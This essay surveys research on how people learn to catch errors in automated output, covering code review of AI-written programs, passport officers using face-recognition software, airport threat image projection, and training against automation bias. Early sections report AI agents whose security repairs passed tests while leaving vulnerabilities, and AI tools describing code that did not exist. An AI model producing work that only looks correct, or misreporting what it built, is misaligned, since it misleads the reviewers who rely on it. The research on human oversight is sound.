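A developer who has approved an agent's plan still has to judge the resulting code. Code seems unusually useful for learning some of a model's faults, because anyone can run it and see what happens. A program that calls a nonexistent function crashes within seconds, whereas a radiologist may wait years to hear about a missed tumour. But many faults in code don't cause a crash, and a reviewer may hear about those months later or never.

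### Quick and delayed feedback

Developers usually check code with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A failed test reveals a problem immediately, but code that passes every test may still fail in cases nobody thought to include.

Tests often miss security holes. The benchmark in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) attacks applications written by models, and the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that otherwise worked correctly. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), AI agents repaired code in 1,030 runs on security-focused tasks, and 170 of the repairs looked successful but left a vulnerability. A reviewer who relied on the tests would have counted all 170 as evidence that the agents were good at security.

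Poor design takes even longer to notice. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) cites a study of open-source projects that adopted an AI coding agent. Development sped up at first, but the code became more complex and stayed that way, and projects with more complex code later slowed down. A developer who struggles with tangled code months later will rarely be able to trace the problem to one change she approved.

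Developers eventually find out about some hidden faults. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and all but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Most had done so more than once or twice.

Some of the models' faults also follow patterns that a reviewer could learn. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a study that sorted 333 bugs in AI-written Python code into ten types. The most common were misread requirements and missed corner cases, which are unusual inputs such as an empty list. The table lists what reviewers could plausibly learn from routine use, based on how soon each kind of fault is discovered.

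| Fault | When the reviewer is likely to find out | Could routine use teach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function that doesn't exist | When the code runs | Yes |
| Misreading a requirement | When someone tries the feature | Probably |
| Missing a corner case | When the unusual input turns up | Partly |
| Leaving a security hole | After an audit or an attack, or never | Hardly |
| Making the design too complex | Gradually, as later changes get harder | Hardly |

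If this is right, routine use is best at teaching reviewers to spot faults that running the code would expose anyway. The security failures in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* also followed recurring patterns, but a reviewer could learn those patterns only from someone who had already found the vulnerabilities.

Visible failures may also be getting rarer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding* analysis found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. People wrote some of that broken code, so the fall doesn't measure Claude's error rate. But developers who spend less time repairing code have fewer chances to see how it goes wrong.

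What a reviewer learns about one model's code may not apply to another's. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic code checkers on human and AI-written programs and found that the kinds of defects differed between humans and AI, and that defect rates differed between models. Many of the defects were minor, and about 202,000 of those in the human-written Python were a single type of warning. Still, a reviewer who has spent years reading colleagues' code may look for the wrong things in a model's.

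Developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) had noticed recurring behaviors in their AI tools, such as describing parts of the code that didn't exist. They also noted that familiar patterns can make a tool seem more reliable than it is.

### Finding planted defects

Researchers can test reviewers directly by planting defects in code. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the provided checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

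One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Beginners fixed 16.7% of these silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

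Most people who missed a defect had tried to check the code. In 65 of 71 attempts, they did something beyond running the required checks, but they often only reran the example or asked the agent to review its own work. In five attempts, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they failed to fix.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then did much better on the remaining three.

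| Share of tasks with a silent defect | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

The share of people who did extra checking stayed the same, so the improvement seems to have come from better checks. Seeing the results may have taught participants what to look for, but practice with the tasks could also explain the gain, and there was no comparison group that didn't see the results. One participant said that failing a task had made him suspect a trap. A reviewer who expects traps might also "correct" code that was already right, and Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often that happened. The figures therefore don't show whether participants got better at telling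 right code from wrong or became less willing to accept any code.

Any extra suspicion may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If suspicion does fade this quickly, it may help little at work, where a developer may see dozens of good changes between two bad ones.

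In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how much having produced a program helps people find changes to it. Their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then secretly altered both programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find the changes. Participants also searched a third program they had never seen.

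| Code | Share of bugs found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of searching, which is worthwhile for a short program if the missed bugs do little harm. Participants said they had found 59% of the bugs in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot-assisted code.

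Developers who use agents may remember even less. Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment in which students who built a website with an agent could answer fewer questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the agent users' early lead in that experiment largely disappeared when they had to extend their work without the agent. The same source quotes a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, which is too much new code for anyone to know as well as code they wrote by hand.

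Programming skill also helped in Oertel and colleagues' experiment. Each extra point of self-rated skill on a five-point scale went with 37% less time per bug found. Among people who rated their skill equally, though, an extra year of professional experience went with about 5% more time, possibly because those with more years had taken longer to reach the same level. The result fits Ericsson's finding that years on the job predict performance poorly.

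Across all three kinds of code, the effect of experience with coding models was too small to distinguish from zero. For the chatbot-assisted code alone, each extra point of experience went with about 35% more time per bug, possibly because people who are used to generated code read it less closely as they go along. But this analysis was unplanned and the study had only 35 participants, so the result could easily be a fluke. An older experiment, *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), likewise found that people with more programming experience completed more tasks correctly, while frequent use of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had no significant effect.

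These results are evidence against the idea that using AI tools makes people better at finding bugs in general. They are weaker evidence about model-specific expertise, because researchers had planted the defects. Knowing exactly where Claude tends to go wrong would not help someone find a plus sign that Oertel had changed. The ignored refund is more like a mistake a model might make, but it wasn't a recurring fault of a model that participants had used for months. A fairer test would use a model's own common errors and compare its regular users with equally skilled programmers who normally use another model.

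### Believing that the tool helps

People can misjudge the security of code they produce with AI. In 2023, Perry and colleagues had 47 people solve programming tasks, some of them with an early OpenAI model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) recounts that people with the model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, yet rated their solutions as more secure. AI doesn't always make code less secure, though. One experiment with 58 people found only marginal differences in security, and another with 25 found that Copilot improved it on the harder of two problems. But when a program works, its author sees no sign of a hidden weakness and may take the fact that it runs smoothly as evidence of quality.

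People can also misjudge something as easy to measure as time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

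The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. At that rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, while the developers would believe it had taken 48.

These developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They had years of feedback on how long their work took, but they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. A reviewer who never learns which approved changes were faulty is in a similar position.

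The developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code. Only 25% of the people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* said they read every line thoroughly before running the code. Knowing their projects well may have helped the developers in the trial see what was wrong with a suggestion, even if checking it took time.

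Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and developers didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the skill might take longer to learn. Then a second developer, who had reported little experience with Cursor, corrected that to over 100 hours. Adding that developer's tasks reduced the apparent gain to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether long use helps.

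The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though either figure could be due to chance. Many developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, so METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the real gains were probably larger.

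Beliefs about those gains remain hard to check. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in the value of their work. As with Anthropic's longer-standing chatbot users, learning may not explain the difference, and the more experienced respondents may also have overestimated their gains by more. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR tentatively suggests that knowing about the earlier trial had made their estimates more realistic.

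### Knowing what the code should do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding* analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task from novice to expert. The rating measures domain expertise, unlike Anthropic's comparison of longer-standing and newer chatbot users. An experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules her script must follow.

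Claude also judged whether each session succeeded. A "verified" success needed firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions that had the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and whose users had similar occupations.

| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
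| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

The sessions that ran into trouble come closest to oversight, because the user often had to work out what had gone wrong and redirect Claude. But Anthropic identified trouble by signs such as error messages, failed tests and user complaints, so a session in which Claude left a security hole that nobody noticed would look trouble-free and could count as a verified success.

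Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings are not independent. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes badly may make a capable user look like a novice. For example, 25 of 100 novices and 25 of 100 experts might succeed. If Claude mistook 10 of the successful novices for experts and 15 of the unsuccessful experts for novices, the success rates would appear to be 14% for novices and 37% for experts, even though expertise made no difference. Nothing suggests that Claude's ratings were that far off, but smaller errors of this kind could account for part of the gap.

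In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached verified success only slightly more often than everyone else (34% versus 29%). Programming skill seems to have mattered more in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because every participant had a written list of requirements. In ordinary work, the user often has to supply the requirements. The first time she uses Claude Code, the accountant may notice that a script treats refunds wrongly, because she knows what the total should be. She is much less likely to notice that the script also exposes her clients' records.

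## Passport officers using face recognition software

Research at the Australian Passport Office compared people who had used a tool for years with people whom an employer had trained as specialists in the same task, which none of the studies of code review did. Someone who already holds a passport may apply for another under a false name, so the office uses software to compare each applicant's photo with those of existing passport holders. The software returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant.

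### Daily users, examiners and students

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on this job using real passport photos and the passport office's software. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds per list to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched. Each person judged 180 lists and received no feedback.

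| Group | People | Average time at the passport office | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | none | 47.6% |
| Officers who used the system daily | 24 | 8.2 years | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 4.3 years | 69.1% |

The daily users had little training and checked about 60 lists a day on average, as one of many steps in processing applications. The examiners were specialists who studied suspected frauds in detail. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the daily users, but would have caught no frauds.

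More time would probably not have helped the untrained group. In a separate experiment without a time limit, 36 students made errors on 55% of the lists for adult applicants and 61% of those for children.

The groups were so small that the true difference could have been anywhere from the daily users doing about 8 points better than untrained people to doing 7 points worse. The daily users were also almost 20 years older on average, which might have hidden some benefit of practice if face matching gets harder with age. But any benefit was probably much smaller than the examiners' 21-point lead.

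The three groups did not differ significantly in their threshold for declaring a match, so the examiners did better because they were better at telling matching faces from non-matching ones. When the applicant was on the list, they found the right face about 18 points more often than the other groups and chose a wrong one about 20 points less often. They were also about 25 points more accurate when the applicant wasn't on the list.

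However, examiners were as likely as anyone else to say that the applicant was absent when he or she was on the list. This is probably the most dangerous mistake, because an officer who sees no match lets the application through, while one who picks the wrong face still flags it, and an examiner may then find the right one. Seven examiners are too few to rule out a difference, but their expertise may do more to protect innocent applicants than to catch fraud.

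### Why 60 lists a day may teach so little

A passport officer who misses a fraud usually never finds out, like a radiologist who overlooks a tumour. *You shall not pass* describes the same problem among identity card checkers, who are more likely to learn of a mistake when they have rejected a genuine card.

Fraudulent passport applications are also rare. White and colleagues cite an estimate of 1 in 400. An officer who reviewed 60 lists a day for 230 working days a year would handle about 35 fraudulent applications a year, and only some of those would come from people who already had a passport under another name. The test showed each participant 90 matches in about 40 minutes, more than an officer would see in two and a half years at that rate.

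The comparisons are also unusually difficult. A database of a million faces contains many strangers who look alike, and the software is designed to find them. In an older experiment, people were wrong about 30% of the time when they looked for a face among ten photos that researchers had chosen, all taken on the same day. In the passport test, an adult applicant's two photos were taken almost ten years apart on average. White and colleagues attribute the errors on lists without the applicant to the look-alikes, because ageing can't explain those errors.

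Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) found in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* that both experienced and inexperienced reviewers made fewer correct matches and raised more false alarms with lists of 100 faces than with shorter lists. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* that the system Italian police use returns 50 candidates from a database of more than ten million images.

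Still, the examiners' score shows that the photos contained usable clues. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the environment was regular enough for people to develop some skill, and feedback was the most obvious thing the daily users lacked.

### Large differences between officers

Officers also struggle to match faces without software. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office compare students standing at their desks with photos on a laptop. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else and wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine ones. The photos were only days old, and the researchers chose the impostors from just 17 students of each sex, so a real impostor could be much harder to spot.

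In a second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photos. The officers took much longer but were no more accurate overall. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test in which people decide whether two photos show the same person, officers averaged 79%, compared with 81% in the general population.

Accuracy was unrelated to length of service in all three tests, though the officers averaged more than eight years in the job. Their training, in which they learned to break a face into parts and compare each one, didn't seem to help either. But all except three of the 49 officers had taken the course, so the study could not properly compare trained with untrained officers.

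Some officers scored 100% and others below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores in the candidate-list study ranged from 20% to 85%. Employers may therefore get more accurate officers by testing applicants on the task than by waiting for them to gain experience.

People who compare faces in their daily work sometimes outperform novices, though 12 of the 29 tests reviewed in *Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* found no significant difference between professionals and novices. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, examiners and people who review faces as part of their job both outperformed students. These professionals may have had more training or natural ability than the Australian officers, so this result doesn't show that they learned by doing the work.

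### Whether training made the examiners better

The examiners may have been good at matching faces before anyone trained them. The passport office had no formal selection test, but people who were good at the task may have been more likely to seek the job or stay in it.

It is possible to estimate how much selection could explain. Suppose that an office could perfectly identify the best quarter of a group like the daily users, whose scores had a mean of 48.1% and a standard deviation of 15.9 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average of that quarter would be

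$$48.1 + 15.9 \times \frac{\varphi(0.674)}{0.25} \approx 68.3$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, 0.674 standard deviations above the mean. Selection alone could therefore produce almost the whole of the examiners' advantage. Informal selection would be much less precise, so it probably explains only part of it.

People with great natural ability can do as well as examiners. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave the candidate-list test to seven "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces without special training. They scored 76%, not significantly different from the examiners' 69%.

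But examiners seem to reach their answers differently from super-recognisers. In another test, examiners did no better than students when they saw a pair of faces for two seconds, but did better when they had 30 seconds. Super-recognisers did well even in two seconds, but they sometimes declared with high confidence that two strangers were the same person, which no examiner did. If examiners simply had a natural gift, they would probably behave more like super-recognisers, so their slow, cautious method probably owes something to training.

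Noyes (2025) reports in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* that examiners and professional teams outperformed untrained people at matching masked faces. But Yates, Cavazos and Jeckeln (2024) found in *Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers* that examiners did no better than untrained people on faces of another race.

Most training that agencies give their staff is much shorter than the training examiners get, and some of it doesn't work. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) evaluated four courses. Two one-hour online courses and a half-day course produced no measurable improvement. The 204 trainees on the half-day course had done facial comparison work for seven years on average, and 93% of them believed the course had made them more accurate.

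A three-day course for British police staff improved scores on the Glasgow test. But on a test that resembled their casework, trainees scored 72% afterwards and a comparison group scored 71%. Senior colleagues also mentor examiners over a long period, which may matter more than formal courses.

### Learning from feedback on faces

Feedback on each answer can improve face matching quickly. In *Feedback training for facial image comparison* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 84 students judged 40 pairs of photos in about ten minutes. Half of the students found out after each pair whether they had been right, and their accuracy rose from 82% on the first eight pairs to 92% on the last eight. The other half practised without feedback and scored 85% at both stages.

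The researchers also tested whether the benefit carried over to new faces. They screened 1,440 students and recruited 56 who were very good at matching faces and 56 who were poor at it. Everyone judged 168 pairs, with or without feedback, and then judged a new set of faces without feedback. Feedback made the poor matchers more accurate on the new faces, enough that they no longer differed significantly from the good matchers. It had no detectable effect on the good matchers. The experiment did not test how long the improvement lasted.

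All the courses that Towler and colleagues reviewed also gave some feedback, so feedback evidently doesn't guarantee a benefit. The short courses may have offered too few examples, or advice that didn't help. Telling people which features to look at can work better. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (Towler, Keshwa and colleagues, 2021), novices became more accurate after learning to focus on the most informative parts of the face. These are the ears and marks on the skin, according to *The six-minute training hack can improve face recognition skills* (2021), an article from the researchers' university, UNSW.

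### Matching faces and knowing the software

All this training concerns faces, so it builds domain expertise. An officer with a candidate list needs little model-specific expertise, because the software doesn't identify any of the candidates as the applicant. Its most serious error is leaving the right face off the list, so the officer can't see it. In a benchmark test on police photos, the passport office's software did this in about 10% of searches. White and colleagues put the matching photo on the list in their experiment, so they did not test how people deal with such failures.

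Officers could still learn some things about the software. Participants in the passport test were more accurate when the applicant wasn't white (52%, compared with 48%). White and colleagues suggest the software may have found closer look-alikes for white applicants because most Australian passport holders are white. An officer who knew this could take extra care with white applicants' lists. The Italian system also gives each candidate a similarity percentage, and an officer could learn how reliable a given percentage is. As with the AI confidence scores in Li and Steyvers's experiment, that would probably require finding out which candidates were true matches.

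Airport passport gates resemble other kinds of AI oversight more closely, because the software gives a verdict and a person can overrule it. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) imitated these gates by labelling pairs of photos "same" or "different". Thirty students were told to ignore the labels because some were wrong. When the photos showed the same person, the students were right 81% of the time with a correct label and 72% with a wrong one. When the photos showed different people, they were right 69% of the time with a correct label and 61% with a wrong one.

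*Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that people matched faces more accurately with help from a simulated face recognition system, but remained less accurate than the system by itself. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that people normally find easy.

Face recognition software has improved greatly since the passport study. In the international test that Towler, Dunn and colleagues describe, ten programs performed about as well as examiners and super-recognisers. The best systems now outperform most people on good photos but still struggle with poor images and bad lighting, according to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. Officers could learn to be more careful with such images, but people also find them hard.

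Using the software may also change how much people trust it. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, novices trusted a simulated system more after working with it. Those who did best with its help tended to be already good at matching faces. The researchers suggest that professionals who use such software regularly may trust it even more, but they did not test any professionals.

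## Training that shows people the errors they rarely meet

The trained facial examiners at the Australian Passport Office did far better than its daily users, but some of the examiners may have been more talented to begin with. There is more evidence about training from airport security. Airport screeners also search for something they almost never find, and many airports deliberately show them artificial examples.

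### Why people miss rare threats

An airport screener inspects X-ray images of bags and trays and either clears each one or rejects it, usually for a hand search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that screeners often make this decision in only about six seconds. The images are hard to read because their colours represent density and material, and overlapping objects show through one another.

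A baggage screener may never see a real threat in an entire career, according to *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues, 2021). Hand searches show which rejected bags were harmless, so screeners learn about false alarms on the job but almost nothing about weapons.

When targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them and raise fewer false alarms, which means their threshold for reporting a target has risen. Eye-tracking studies have found that people also more often stop searching before looking at the target, and more often fail to recognise it when they do look at it.

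In the bell-curve model of signal detection, the threshold affects the two rates as follows:

$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested professional screeners on images of which half contained a gun or knife. Without any automated help, the screeners averaged a d′ of 2.29 and a c of 0.43, which corresponds to finding 76% of the weapons and rejecting 6% of the harmless bags. Suppose that rarity raised c to 1.2 and left d′ unchanged. The same screeners would then find only 48% of the weapons and reject 1% of the harmless bags.

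Someone who checks a very accurate AI model is in a similar position. As the model improves, its errors become rarer, and the overseer may miss a larger share of those that remain.

### How threat image projection works

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-rays of threats, such as guns or bombs, into X-rays of real passengers' bags. The software sets the threat's position and angle, then merges the two images, adjusting the colour and brightness to account for the bag's other contents. The screener clears or rejects the bag as usual, without knowing whether the software has altered the image. The system then reveals whether it had inserted a threat and records whether the screener caught it.

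Threat image projection makes threats more common, which should keep the screener's threshold for reporting one from rising. It also provides the outcome feedback that the job lacks. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, suggest that frequent feedback could also improve detection by motivating screeners. Their study measured how realistic the images were and did not test whether projection makes screeners better at finding weapons.

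Airports also use projected threats to assess their staff. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work if they catch too few of these threats. An airport would also have to count the harmless bags each screener rejects to know whether a screener who catches more threats is better at telling them from harmless items or just more willing to reject bags.

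The method depends on projected threats looking like real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from one European airport. The screeners judged that 24% of the images contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. They judged 26% to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The figure was 8% when the software had projected the threat onto a bag and 65% when it had used loose items in a tray.

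Screeners might therefore learn to spot bad image editing, and their hit rates would then overstate their skill with real weapons. At this airport they caught 88% of projected threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they must have caught about 82% of the others, because

$$0.34 \times 100\% + 0.66 \times 82\% \approx 88\%$$

So the unrealistic images could have inflated the hit rate by about six percentage points at most. The raters had also just spent an hour learning about such flaws and had no time limit, so they probably noticed more of them than a screener would at work.

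Repetition may be a bigger problem. The airport projected the average stored threat about 376 times in a year. Each screener would have seen only some of those projections, but regular staff could still learn to recognise the stored threats. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which practice made people much better at identifying weapons, but part of the improvement applied only to the images they had practised on. An organisation that plants errors in an AI model's output would have the same problem if it reused a small set of errors.

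### Training and time on the job

Screeners also practise on computers away from the checkpoint. Chavaillaz and colleagues describe a four-year study of 5,717 screeners in which detection improved with hours of this training. The gains were large up to about 50 hours and then tailed off along a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of training adds the same amount. Going from 50 to 100 hours therefore helps as much as going from 25 to 50.

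EU rules require screeners to do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. A screener who did only the minimum would take just over four years to reach 50 hours, not counting initial training. The ability to recognise a gun is still useful after four years, but knowledge of one AI model's errors may not be.

Screeners accumulate hours of training and years of work together, so the curve can't show how much they learned from the job itself. The experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues doesn't separate the two either. It compared 30 certified screeners, who had all been trained and had worked for an average of about a year and a half, with 30 students who had never done the job.

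The experiment does show how people with domain expertise use an unfamiliar aid. Half of each group could turn on software that indicated whether a bag contained a weapon and, if they wished, marked where it was. The software was right on 75% of the images. It flagged every bag that contained a weapon, but it sometimes marked the wrong object in those bags or raised a false alarm on a bag without one. The researchers told participants only that it might sometimes fail.

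| | Screeners without aid | Screeners with aid | Students without aid | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Threshold, c | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Agreed when the aid reported a weapon | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Agreed when the aid reported none | – | 96% | – | 88% |

The aid improved the students' ability to tell whether a weapon was present, but not the screeners'. It made both groups more willing to report a weapon. Students with the aid still did much worse than screeners without it.

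The screeners agreed with about 76% of the aid's alerts, close to its actual reliability. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners' experience helped them judge how good the aid was. A simpler explanation is that someone who is good at seeing guns will often agree with an aid that is usually right about guns, even without looking at its advice. Judging by the scores of people who worked without the aid, screeners who ignored it would have agreed with roughly 62% of its alerts and students with 40%. The actual figures were 14 and 18 points higher, so the aid may have swayed both groups about equally. The screeners had never used this aid before, and their advantage most likely came from knowing what weapons look like.

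### Experiencing a failure or only hearing about it

Training can also concentrate on the failures of a particular aid. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a part such as a valve broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs.

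The students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults without the aid, then practised with it in a second session. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check its work. For half of the students, it worked perfectly throughout the practice. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they knew about both. In the test afterwards, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Later it missed another, and at the end it gave a wrong diagnosis.

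| | Only warned of failures | Had met missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practicing with faults that the system missed made people much better at noticing the first such fault in the test. By the second, the group without this practice had almost caught up, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The benefit of the training was that people could learn this before a real failure.

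But the practice did not make people less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same Berlin researchers, people who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system any more closely while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function an aid performs. For an AI that marks tumours, that would mean practising with both false marks and missed tumours.

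The groups were so small that 18% was two people. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students and a similar aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before another wrong one. According to *Misuse of automation*, a shorter account of the experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, all the students had been told in advance that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it.

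Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail, nine (20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 44 who had seen one early failure, two (5%) did. The amount of trouble-free use made no significant difference. Six students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five students did after 20.

Unlike a higher rejection rate, more checking can help people tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones, because the gauges could confirm a diagnosis as well as contradict it. But five of the 11 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that contradicted it. Four of them could not correctly recall those readings, so they had probably looked without paying attention. A record of which screens an overseer opened would not show whether they had paid attention.

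The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes, more pessimistically, that simple practice can't overcome complacency about automation and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with that if "prevent" means eliminate, because even after practice with the aid's failures, some people overlooked a fault the aid had missed or accepted its wrong diagnosis. But reducing such errors from 20% to 5% would still be well worth doing in most jobs.

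### Teaching people where a model is weak

An early failure can make people check everything more carefully, but teaching them which outputs to check would be more efficient. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to produce such lessons automatically.

Their method needs a set of cases with known answers. Some people judge the cases alone, and others judge them with the model's help, which shows when people tend to rely on it. The researchers can then work out, for each case, whether a person would have done better using the model or ignoring it.

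Next, software converts every case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, as points on a map do. An algorithm looks for regions of this map where people's habits serve them badly. The gain from teaching a rule for a region is

$$G = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{region}} \left(\ell_i^{\,\text{habit}} - \ell_i^{\,\text{rule}}\right)$$

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose that a region contains 100 photos of roads at night. If people following their usual habits get 30 wrong, and accepting the model's answer every time would get 12 wrong, the rule "use the AI here" has a gain of 18. The algorithm adds the region with the largest gain it can find, then searches for the next. It avoids regions that are too small or too large to be useful, and those where the best choice varies too much from case to case.

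A language model then describes each region, starting from captions of 15 cases inside it and five outside. The software searches for cases outside the region that match the description and cases inside that don't, then prompts the model to revise it. In one example, the first description mentioned highways at night in various kinds of weather. It left out an important feature, the lack of traffic, which the model added after the software found a counterexample of a busy city street.

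Each lesson begins with a case from one region. The learner answers it with the model's help and finds out whether they and the model were right. The learner then sees the rule, a description of the region, a comparison of people's accuracy there with the model's, and more examples. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong. In an earlier version, learners had to describe the regions themselves, and only half did so accurately. Those who did performed significantly better afterwards, so Mozannar and colleagues decided to supply the descriptions.

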